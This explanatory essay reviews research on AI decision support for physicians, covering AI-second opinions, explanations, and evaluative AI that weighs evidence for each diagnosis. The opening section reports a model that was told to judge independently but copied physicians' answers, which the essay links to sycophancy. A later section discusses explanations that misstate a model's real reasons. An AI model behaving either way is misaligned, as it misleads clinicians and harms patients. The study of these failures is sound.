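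Everett and colleagues call their study exploratory, and its written cases leave out much of a doctor's work. Each case supplied the history, examination and test results, so physicians didn't have to decide what to ask or examine. In a clinic, an early answer from either the physician or the AI could affect what the physician looks for. The researchers also planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the trial did not directly test which order better protects physicians from a wrong verdict.

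### When the model anchors on the physician

The AI-second group may also have received worse advice. Physicians in that group pasted the case and their own answers into the system together. The model was instructed to analyze the case independently before considering their answers, but transcripts suggested that it did not always do so.

To check, the researchers sampled 29 cases from each group, all from the same two patient descriptions. They counted how often the model's supposedly independent list included all three of a physician's original diagnoses. For the AI-first cases, they compared the model's lists with the answers of AI-second physicians, which the model had never seen. All three diagnoses appeared in 3% of the AI-first cases and 48% of the AI-second cases. For next steps, the lists overlapped completely in 24% of the AI-first cases and 52% of the AI-second cases.

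The researchers made this comparison after the trial, and two patient descriptions are a narrow sample, but a gap between 1 case in 29 and 14 in 29 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model listed five diagnoses, so it could repeat the physician's three and still add two of its own. The overlap therefore does not mean that the model always gave up a better answer, but each repeated diagnosis left less room for one she had missed.

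Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

Copying spoils a second opinion because agreement is informative only if disagreement was possible. Suppose a physician's diagnoses are right 75% of the time, and an independent model agrees with her in 90% of the cases where she is right and 30% of those where she is wrong. Its agreement raises the probability that she is right to 90%. Now suppose the model has seen her answer and agrees in 95% of the cases where she is right and 80% of those where she is wrong. Its agreement then raises the probability only to 78%, although the two responses look the same to her.

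She may feel equally reassured by both. Nearly all the physicians in each group said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their lists of diagnoses. If the model repeats "acute coronary syndrome" because the physician typed it, she may give the antiplatelet drugs more confidently than if she had consulted nobody.

The trial suggests that telling a model to ignore an answer is not enough. A safer design would send the model only the patient's record, without the physician's answer, and save its analysis while the physician writes hers. The model could then receive both analyses and compare them. The physician should also see the model's original analysis unchanged, in case the model understates the disagreement in its comparison.

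The patient's record can reveal the physician's suspicion to the model before she enters her answer, for example if an earlier note reads "probable acute coronary syndrome". The software could remove such impressions and leave the findings, but some impressions, such as a specialist's reading of a scan, may be evidence the model needs.

If the model analyzed the case without seeing the physician's answer, it would not anchor on her view, and she would still answer before seeing the model's. Their errors would not be fully independent, because a misleading case can lead both to err, as the Spanish trial of a diagnostic assistant showed. The physician would still have to decide what to do when she and the model disagree.

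## Do explanations help an expert catch a wrong verdict?

When a physician and an AI assistant disagree, the assistant's reasons might settle the matter. If it displays "Acute coronary syndrome" with its reasons, the physician can check them against the patient's condition, and a weak argument should reveal a wrong diagnosis. If this works, experts have little need for frameworks, because a verdict with reasons would be nearly as quick to use as a bare verdict and would still let them catch mistakes. Researchers in explainable AI, who try to make models' outputs understandable, have tested the idea with heatmaps, highlighted words and, more recently, prose explanations.

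### More agreement, right or wrong

In early studies, people made better decisions when an AI explained its answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI 75%. Anything that made people agree with such an AI more often would raise their scores, even if it didn't help them notice its errors.

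Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and unaided people did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

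People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence got 89% of the beer reviews right, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. When an explanation was added, accuracy was 88%. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the logic questions they lowered it when the AI was wrong.

The confidence figure may have left little for explanations to add. Seven of the AI's eight errors on each set of 50 reviews were among the 25 on which it was less confident, so people could already tell from the figure where to be careful.

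Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people did 5% better with an explanation than with the confidence figure alone. Most people could spot these errors unaided, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have begun to distrust the AI early.

Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the words that supported each of the two possible answers, similar to Miller's later proposal to give evidence for and against every option. In a pilot study, this pushed people less towards wrong answers. It did not significantly improve overall accuracy in the main study, and fewer people found it useful.

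In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with 457 hospital clinicians (physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants). The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased model. One such biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

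Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI, and the table shows how much the models changed their accuracy.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
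| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the points that clinicians lost to the biased models, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even a 7.2-point improvement would leave more than a third of the loss. To catch the error, a clinician had to realise that a bright patch over the bones meant the model was relying on them, and know that bone density has no bearing on pneumonia.

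Written explanations do not necessarily help experts catch a wrong verdict. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists adopted about 30% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses whether or not it explained its reasoning. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which visual explanations also gave 35 neurosurgeons little help. Their accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's answer, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced it. The second gain could be due to chance.

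Dermatologists benefited from explanations in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024). In the larger of two groups, accuracy rose from 77.8% with the AI's prediction alone to 81.0% with the prediction and an explanation. Of the 76 dermatologists across the two groups, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. These results include cases the AI got right, so the dermatologists may have gained by accepting more correct advice rather than by rejecting more wrong advice.

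### When is an explanation worth checking?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that the results were disappointing because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the likely benefit, and in most earlier studies, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. Someone who has to read a whole passage to judge the AI's argument about it might as well answer the question herself, or skip the reading and accept the AI's answer.

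Suppose a physician can make a routine decision alone in 10 minutes and would give up an hour to avoid getting it wrong. The AI is wrong one time in ten. If she accepts its answers without checking, she spends no time on the decisions, but the errors are as bad for her as losing an average of 6 minutes per case (a tenth of 60). Working out each case herself would take 10 minutes, so she accepts the AI's answers and catches none of its errors.

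Now the AI adds an explanation that she can check in 2 minutes, and checking exposes 80% of wrong answers. When she finds an error, she works out the case herself. On average, she spends 2 minutes checking and 0.8 minutes redoing the 8% of cases where she finds an error, and loses 1.2 minutes to the 2% where she misses one. The total is 4 minutes, so checking is now her best choice. If the explanation took 5 minutes to check, the total would be 7 minutes and she would go back to accepting the AI's answers without checking.

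In general, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *L* the cost of a wrong decision, *R* the cost of doing the task alone, *V* the cost of checking, and *d* the share of errors that checking exposes. Accepting costs *eL*, and checking costs *V* + *e*[*dR* + (1 − *d*)*L*]. Checking is therefore cheaper than accepting when

*V* < *e* × *d* × (*L* − *R*).

With the numbers above, the limit is 0.1 × 0.8 × 50, or 4 minutes. A physician who accepts unexplained answers does so because checking them would take her longer than that. An explanation, however good it sounds, can change her choice only if it makes the answer quicker to verify or lets her catch more errors with the same effort.

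The limit also shrinks as the AI improves. If the AI were wrong one time in a hundred, the physician would gain from checking only if it took less than 24 seconds. Higher stakes raise the limit. The example assumes that the physician knows the error rate, is always right working alone, and never rejects a correct answer, so it shows the direction of these effects better than their size.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument on 731 people recruited online, who had to find the right exit from a maze. The AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, and when the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In large mazes, which were hard to solve alone, people accepted wrong answers less often when they saw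 the path.

The form of the explanation also mattered. When the AI described the same path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted as many wrong answers as they did with no explanation, because the directions took so much effort to follow. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the payment for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, as the argument predicts.

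A maze is an unusually favourable case, because a path through a wall proves that the answer is wrong. Medical explanations seldom contain such proof. Suppose the assistant displays "Acute coronary syndrome, because the pain is severe, the patient has high blood pressure and his troponin is raised." The physician can confirm all three reasons in seconds, but doing so reveals almost nothing about whether the diagnosis is wrong, because the explanation omits the evidence against it, the weak left pulse. To make checking more useful, the assistant would have to mention the findings that do not fit its answer, and its explanation would then contain much of what a framework contains.

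### Lay people, students and doctors

An expert might notice that the pulse is missing from the explanation, while a lay person would not know to look for it. *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two groups. Columbia reported from this study that physicians deferred more to suggestions they saw first. An earlier version, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), has the detailed figures.

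In the first experiment, 623 lay people looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI classified ten of them correctly. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

With the bare prediction, people's accuracy rose by 8.6 points when the AI was right and fell by 14.6 when it was wrong. With the written explanation, it rose by 13.4 and fell by 21.1. If people reacted the same way to other AIs, written explanations would give them better average accuracy than bare predictions whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A developer of such an AI who looked only at the average would conclude that explanations work, even though they made people worse at resisting the AI's errors.

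The misleading explanations rarely contained made-up details. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." The mole did look abnormal, so a layperson had no obvious reason to object.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the skin disease in a photograph, a much harder task. Their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The AI's errors hardly reduced their accuracy, whatever form the explanation took. Xu and colleagues infer that physicians check an explanation against what they already know, whereas lay people use it to form an opinion.

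That may be true, but physicians who are right about one time in nine have little accuracy to lose. Some may have replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's, which would not change their accuracy. So the experiment is weaker evidence of resistance than it first appears, especially since wrong advice clearly lowered the accuracy of the radiologists in Dratsch's study and the clinicians in Jabbour's, who were more accurate to begin with.

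The written explanations also did not clearly help the physicians, who gained 17.7 points with them and 25.8 with the bare prediction. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. However, physicians who saw the written explanations had a better sense of when they were right, with a correlation between confidence and accuracy of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI.

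Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students and found more "deferential" participants among them than among the physicians, meaning people who got nothing right when the AI was wrong. That definition also covers people who ignored the AI and made their own mistakes, so part of the difference may be that students know less dermatology. The same caution applies to the effect of order. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the deferential share was 19 points higher when the AI's answer came first, but the two orders led to about the same final accuracy.

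*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, a randomised trial with 111 students. The students had not yet begun clinical training, according to an editorial on the trial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026). They answered 25 multiple-choice questions about patients, taken from the US medical licensing exam. One group worked without AI, another received explanations that experts had verified, and a third received explanations that sounded authoritative but contained errors.

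The flawed explanations significantly reduced students' accuracy, and the correct ones did not significantly improve it. Both kinds made students more confident, and those who saw flawed explanations tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong. Teng and colleagues conclude that for novices the benefits of correct explanations do not outweigh the risks of misleading ones. A model that rarely gave misleading explanations might still cause little harm overall. But the trial suggests that students cannot rely on their confidence to tell whether an explanation is correct, because flawed explanations also raise it.

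### Evidence beside the argument

People usually see an explanation together with the evidence behind it, which makes it hard to tell which one they use. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) separated the two by asking 208 lay people to assess an AI's fact-checking verdicts on eight claims, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. Everyone saw the verdict and how certain the AI was, and could click to read the two documents it had relied on. One group also saw an argument for the verdict, another saw an account of what made the AI more or less certain, and a third saw no explanation. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

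| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Account of the AI's certainty | 71% | 32% |
| None | 73% | 36% |

All three groups used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. The differences between the groups could be due to chance, so the explanations did not clearly help or harm participants. Participants said they had based 68% of their decisions on the documents, more than on any other source.

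Explanations did reduce how much people read. Among participants without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with just over half of those with one. An explanation can therefore take the place of the evidence it summarises. A physician who reads "severe pain, raised troponin" may feel no need to open the nurse's note, which contains the word "ripping".

Most participants read the documents because this took only a click. In earlier studies cited by Warren and colleagues, AI answers linked to outside sources, and only 10–28% of people followed the links. This fits the argument about the effort of checking. In early sessions, participants became so absorbed in the documents that they ignored the AI, so the researchers added a five-minute limit and asked people to judge the AI's verdict instead of the claim.

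Every group could read the documents, so the experiment cannot show how many wrong verdicts people would have relied on without the documents. People also judged the documents by superficial signs. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants trusted a document more if it contained statistics.

### Reasons without a recommendation

If people skip the evidence because an argument already gives them the answer, a designer could keep the argument and remove the answer. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested this in the last of its three experiments. Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact about nutrition, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat.

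Every fact came up in three different questions. The first tested what participants already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested what they had learned, without help. Gajos and Mamykina expressed improvement as a share of the possible improvement, so someone who went from 50% right to 75% scored 0.5. If a participant got worse, the researchers divided the loss by the starting score.

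In the first experiment, a simulated AI recommended a meal and explained why. In the second, participants chose a meal first, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their answer. In the third, the AI gave only the explanation, for example that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates, and participants had to work out which meal it favoured.

In each experiment, participants also answered two kinds of question without AI. After one kind, they learned only whether they had been right. After the other, they also received the explanation the AI would have given.

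| AI help | Participants | Improvement while helped | Learning | Learning from "right or wrong" only | Learning from feedback with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer, then both | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of help led to better choices than working without AI. But people who got a recommendation learned no more than they did from being told "right" or "wrong", even though the explanation beside it contained the fact they needed. Those who got only the explanation learned as much as they did from full feedback, and a replication with new participants gave the same result.

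The second experiment's result is surprising because answering first is supposed to make people think. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that participants may have thought harder about their own answer, then accepted or rejected the AI's without using the explanation. If so, cognitive forcing can protect people's existing judgement without adding to it. In the third experiment, participants had to use the explanation because it was the only help they had.

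On this reading, the same sentence about avocados is part of a verdict when it follows a recommendation and a framework when it stands alone. As a framework, it is very narrow, because one fact nearly decides the question. A physician with a dozen conflicting findings has to do much more reasoning to get from the facts to a conclusion.

The experiments also tested lay people making choices with no consequences, and Gajos and Mamykina note that professionals might engage more deeply with explanations. People who enjoy mental effort learned more from explanations alone (0.39, compared with 0.26 for others). The simulated AI was always right, so the experiments cannot show whether people who receive only an explanation are better at catching a false one. Someone wrongly told that a food is high in fat would have no recommendation to resist, but she might still use the false fact to reach a wrong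 answer herself.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Even a correct and relevant explanation may not describe how the machine reached its verdict. The explanations in Xu's study could not have done so, because one model classified the photographs and another, GPT-4V, then wrote a justification for the result, even when the result was wrong.

A language model can reach a diagnosis without writing out any steps. If it later explains the diagnosis to a physician, the steps it gives may not be the ones that led it there, although the same system produced both the diagnosis and the explanation. Reasoning that the model writes out before answering can also leave out something that influenced the answer.

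How much it matters whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer depends on what the physician wants from it. If the assistant writes that the left pulse is weaker than the right, she can check by feeling both wrists. If she confirms the difference, it supports a diagnosis of aortic dissection whether or not the model used it to reach its answer.

A physician cannot check a claim about the model itself in this way. Jabbour's heatmaps could have exposed the biased models only because they showed what those models had actually used. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia because the patient is over 80, but its explanation cites a faint shadow in the right lung. The physician looks at the X-ray, finds something that might be a shadow, and agrees. She may be right about this patient, but she still doesn't know that the model bases its diagnosis on age, and it will do the same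 with the next patient over 80.

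## How can a machine weigh evidence without giving a conclusion?

When an AI assistant explains its verdict, the explanation usually covers only that verdict. A physician who doubts a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome can read the assistant's reasons for it, but they will not help her work out what else could be wrong. Tim Miller's evaluative AI would give her the evidence for and against each plausible diagnosis and leave the choice to her. Other researchers have since put the idea into mathematical form and tested it, with mixed results.

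### Bluster and Prudence

Miller introduces his proposal with two imaginary friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. If you suggest something else, Prudence does the same for that, but never tells you what to do.

When Miller described the two advisers at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. That is weak evidence of which adviser people would use at work, and Miller expects many to choose the one that makes them think less.

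One of Miller's objections to Bluster is about control. A machine that makes a recommendation also determines which option gets a justification. Some systems can answer "Why A and not B?", but the answer is still a case for A that leaves out B's strengths and doesn't compare B with C. Cognitive forcing doesn't solve this problem because, in his view, it only delays Bluster's recommendation.

He also argues that recommendations do not fit the way people make decisions. He draws on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who described how a person notices something puzzling, thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence about each, and settles on one. The psychologist Gary Klein found that experts use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few and then check them one by one. A recommendation changes the puzzle, so a physician who wanted to explain a patient's chest pain now has to explain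 the machine's output.

Miller cites Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. An early hunch is therefore no problem if the doctor tests it. This finding supports critiquing at least as much as it supports displaying every option.

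Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three most plausible of seven possible diagnoses without choosing between them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, she sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, position on the back and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against the diagnosis. She can also select another diagnosis and see the evidence for that one. She doesn't have to commit to an answer first, as she would with a critiquing system, although Miller would also let the tool interrupt if its assessment strongly conflicted with her choice.

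He recommends this approach for uncommon decisions with medium or high stakes, but it does not help people judge how much each outcome matters. The physician can use evidence to estimate how likely a torn aorta is, but she must still decide how much worse it would be to miss one than to order an unnecessary scan. She might reasonably order the scan even if a tear is unlikely.

### Putting a number on evidence

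To build such a tool, designers need a way to measure how strongly a finding supports a diagnosis. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use the weight of evidence, a measure associated with the statistician I. J. Good. For a finding *e* and a hypothesis *h*, it is

weight = log [ *P*(*e* given *h*) / *P*(*e* given not *h*) ].

The fraction is the finding's likelihood ratio. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero leaves the odds unchanged. With logarithms to base 2, a weight of +1 doubles the odds and a weight of −1 halves them. A weak pulse has a likelihood ratio of 5.7 for aortic dissection, so its weight is about +2.5.

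Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition. If the prior odds are the odds before the findings and the posterior odds are those after them, Bayes' rule gives

log posterior odds = log prior odds + the sum of the weights.

This works if the findings are independent of one another, both among patients who have the condition and among those who do not.

Suppose 10% of patients like this one have a certain disease, and the machine has three findings.

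| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Weight (base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | +2.0 |
| Second | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Third | 3 | +1.6 |
| All three | 6 | +2.6 |

A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The findings multiply these odds by 6, which gives 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%. In base-2 logarithms, the same calculation is −3.2 + 2.6 = −0.6.

Now suppose the physician has learned from the patient's wife that his brother died of the same disease. She starts from 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, and the same evidence brings her to 12 to 3, or 80%. A machine that did not know about the brother would report that the patient probably did not have the disease. She could not easily correct that verdict, because she could not tell how much of it came from the findings and how much from the machine's starting point. If she sees the weights, she can apply them to her own starting point, which includes what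 only she knows. But that starting point must not already include any of the three findings, or she would count them twice.

This display is close to a verdict, because the machine can add up the weights for each hypothesis and choose the one with the highest total. Le and colleagues give this as a way for a model to make its own prediction when all the hypotheses start out equally likely. A person can do roughly the same by eye from a bar chart of the weights. A physician who adjusts nothing will reach the machine's conclusion with more work, and perhaps with more confidence because she feels she reached it herself.

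Le and colleagues therefore suggest that experts could also adjust the weights, multiplying each one by a number that reflects how important they consider the finding. For example, a model might treat dense hair in a photograph of a skin lesion as strong evidence. A clinician who knows that hair is irrelevant would multiply its weight by zero.

### Guessing the price of a house

Le and colleagues tested the approach on 302 people recruited online. Each participant judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, using six features such as age, location and number of fireplaces. One group saw the model's prediction and the weight of each feature for that prediction. A second group saw the same weights without the prediction. A third group saw the weights for all three price ranges, also without a prediction.

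| Display | Brier score (lower is better) | Overreliance | Underreliance | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 0.29 | 74% | 18% | 17.9 minutes |
| The same evidence, prediction hidden | 0.30 | 54% | 41% | 18.6 minutes |
| Evidence for every price range | 0.27 | 53% | 24% | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score rewards people for being confident when they are right and unsure when they are wrong. People who saw evidence for every price range scored significantly better than those who saw either of the other displays, but the gain was small. Someone who gave every answer a likelihood of 50% would score 0.25, so even the best group's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

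The effect on reliance was larger. Compared with the prediction, evidence for every range reduced overreliance by 21 points but increased underreliance by 7. This led to more right answers overall because Le and colleagues had deliberately chosen houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. Their formula counts any wrong answer as overreliance when the model is wrong, so their figures imply that people got about 61% of the houses right with evidence for every range and 54% with the prediction. If people reacted the same way to a better model, they would get more houses right with the prediction once the model was right more than about 76% of the time.

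Showing people the evidence for a prediction but hiding the prediction itself did not help, although people in Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiment had done well with an explanation alone. Le and colleagues think the results differed because the nutrition explanations were easier to connect to an answer. A fact about avocados pointed to one of two meals, whereas Le and colleagues' participants saw bars for a price range that the display did not name. In a second experiment, 95 other people explained their choices in writing, and those who saw the bars without the prediction often ignored them and relied on what they knew about houses.

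People who saw the evidence for every price range used it more and noticed when two ranges had similar support. One wrote that "Both medium or low could be viable", which a single prediction would have hidden. But they had little defence against misleading evidence. For one house, all the evidence for a medium price was positive and there was strong evidence against a high price. Everyone chose medium, but the price was high.

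### Tests with better and worse machines

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age, education and working hours. To raise the stakes, he offered participants a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy.

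| Help from the AI | Participants | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommended probability | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The last group had the design closest to Miller's, with one button for the evidence in favour and another for the evidence against. This group had the worst average score, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance. The experiment is evidence only that any benefit was too small or too unreliable to detect, and is not good evidence that the design does harm.

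Only 63% of the people who could request evidence by pressing buttons opened all of it in every round. When participants described how they had decided, those who got any help from the AI also wrote less about the facts. People without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 characteristics, compared with 1.6 among those who could request evidence. Kornowicz suggests that they may have relied on the machine for some of the thinking, which evaluative AI is supposed to prevent.

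The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Kornowicz's model was right about 15 of the 20 people in his sample, or 75%. Le's figures suggest that, at almost exactly that accuracy, showing people evidence for every option would work as well as showing them a prediction. The tasks differed enough that this could be a coincidence, but it makes sense that hiding a machine's answer would help more when the answer is often wrong.

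A third experiment fits the same pattern. In *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition*, Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025) asked 275 people to work out where a ship was heading and whether the coastguard should stop it for illegal fishing. In complex scenarios, participants who saw evidence for and against each possible goal decided more accurately and faster than those who saw either of two displays that explained the software's predictions. They also relied on the software more appropriately. However, the software failed in half of the scenarios.

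### Skin images and security alerts

House prices and incomes are convenient for experiments because anyone can try to guess them. But Miller had experts in mind, and researchers have begun to build tools for expert tasks. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a web application where users select a skin cancer diagnosis and see the evidence for and against it in an image. The application breaks the image into visual features and gives each one a weight.

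A revised version of Le's paper, *From Evidence to Decision*, added skin cancer diagnosis to the work on house prices. *Domain 2*, an online supplement, describes the procedure. Participants diagnosed skin images using both a recommendation and a display of evidence for diagnoses they selected. They then rated the two on a scale from −5 to +5 and discussed them in an interview. The interviewers asked whether participants had looked at the highlighted areas and the weights, and what other evidence they had found. The answers can show how people use a display, in addition to the preferences measured by the ratings.

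The tool's seven features also show why independence matters. Three of them describe irregular pigmentation, and a single dark patch might trigger all three. Suppose each has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the three are independent, together they raise a probability of 10% to 75%. If all three reflect the same finding, the correct figure is 25%. A dermatologist can look at the image and see that the tool has counted the same patch three times, which would be much harder to discover from a verdict.

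*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for security analysts, who check alerts about possible attacks on computer networks. The assistant suggests which information to examine, such as packet counts or traffic content, and shows evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending one. With it, people classified alerts 21% more accurately and took 24% less time.

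However, none of the 13 participants was a security analyst, and the study did not compare giving evidence with giving recommendations. Participants may have improved because the assistant picked out the useful information, regardless of whether it gave them a conclusion. The assistant had learned what to pick by imitating simulated analysts, so real analysts might find its choices less helpful.

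### Arguments instead of weights

Competing evidence can also be presented in writing. After a pretest showed that people had trouble understanding bar charts, Kornowicz added written descriptions. In a "judicial" protocol, the system presents competing diagnoses with a written argument for each, and the doctor acts as the judge. For the man with chest pain, one argument would support acute coronary syndrome and another would support aortic dissection. Researchers have designed a study with medical students and clinicians to compare two such protocols with a single recommendation. They plan to measure diagnostic accuracy, confidence and how much control doctors feel they have over the decision.

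The doctor does not have to interpret any numbers, but she may not see how strong each case is. A language model can write an equally fluent paragraph for a likely diagnosis and a very unlikely one. If both get the same space and confident tone, she may think the evidence is balanced when it is not.

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes representing each finding, diagnosis and treatment as an argument in a network, with links showing which arguments support or attack which others. Each argument and each link starts with a weight between 0 and 1. A formula then calculates each argument's final strength from its starting weight and the strengths of its supporters and attackers.

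This allows longer chains of reasoning than Le's method. A diagnosis can be both a conclusion from the symptoms and a reason for a treatment. One piece of evidence can also undermine another. For example, a note that the blood-pressure cuff was faulty would weaken the reading rather than count directly against a diagnosis.

In the paper's illustration, symptoms such as fever and cough bear on three diagnoses, which in turn bear on three treatments. Each treatment starts at a neutral strength of 0.5. Antivirals and antibiotics both end at 0.40, and a bronchodilator, a drug that opens the airways, ends at 0.31. All three are below 0.5, so the network counts slightly against every treatment. A doctor who saw only the ranking would not know this. These strengths are not probabilities. A starting weight can stand for a symptom's severity, its importance or someone's confidence in it, so the doctor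 would need to know which it represents before changing it.

The main attraction is that if she disagrees with the ranking, she can alter a weight or add a finding and see how the order changes. She can also ask what would have to change for another treatment to come first. Yin and colleagues list rules that a sensible ranking should follow. For example, new evidence for a hypothesis should never lower its rank, and two hypotheses with the same evidence should tie. Several existing formulas satisfy these rules, but it is unclear whether any would keep the ranking stable when the weights change slightly.

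The system calculates the ranking from the network, so an explanation based on the network describes how the system produced the ranking. This partly answers the worry that a machine's stated reasons may not be its real ones. But if a language model supplied the arguments, the network would not show why the model chose those arguments and left out others.

Yin and colleagues have not tested the proposal on people. They regard the ranking as the system's preference rather than a final decision, but doctors may follow whatever the system ranks first, as Spitzer's radiologists tended to do with GPT-4's ranked lists.

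### Who chooses the evidence?

A display without a ranking can also steer people, because most cases contain more evidence than anyone wants to read and the machine has to select some of it. Alshehri and colleagues illustrate their method with a car that could be heading for a supermarket, a petrol station or a park. After each move, the software updates the weight of evidence for each destination. For each one, it then shows the move at which the weight was highest as evidence for, and the move at which it fell most as evidence against.

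These rules are reasonable. The strongest evidence against the park is the turn away from it, even though the weight kept falling afterwards. But the user gets one piece of evidence for the supermarket and none against it, one against the park and none for it, and one piece each for and against the petrol station, so she hardly needs a recommendation. A different rule might have given her a reason to doubt the supermarket.

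The order and emphasis of evidence can matter as much as its selection. Some pilots, for example, could not ignore red highlights on runways they considered safe. A user who chooses which option to examine has some control over the order, but she can also look only at the evidence for her favourite unless the display shows the evidence against it alongside.

Miller accepts that evaluative AI will probably take more effort to use than a recommendation. Experiments have had mixed results on how much time it takes. Kornowicz's participants took about ten seconds longer per estimate when they could request evidence than when they got only a recommendation. Le found no significant difference, but the participants who got a prediction also had a chart to read. Alshehri's participants were faster with evidence in complex scenarios, perhaps because they didn't have to work out the alternatives themselves.

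A more serious problem arises when the machine's list omits the right hypothesis. The weight of evidence compares a hypothesis with the others on the list, so an omission distorts the remaining weights. Suppose the list for the man with chest pain contains only acute coronary syndrome and pericarditis, and about 5% of patients with each condition have a weak pulse on one side. The likelihood ratio is then 1 and the weight is zero, so the display would mark the most important finding in the case as irrelevant.

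If the physician thinks of aortic dissection herself, she can add it, as long as the software accepts hypotheses from users and knows enough about them to calculate the weights. If she doesn't think of it and the machine doesn't list it, a balanced account of the other two diagnoses will not help the patient. A designer could reduce this risk by also showing how common each finding is under each diagnosis. The physician would then see that a weak pulse is rare in both listed conditions, which would give her a reason to look for a third.

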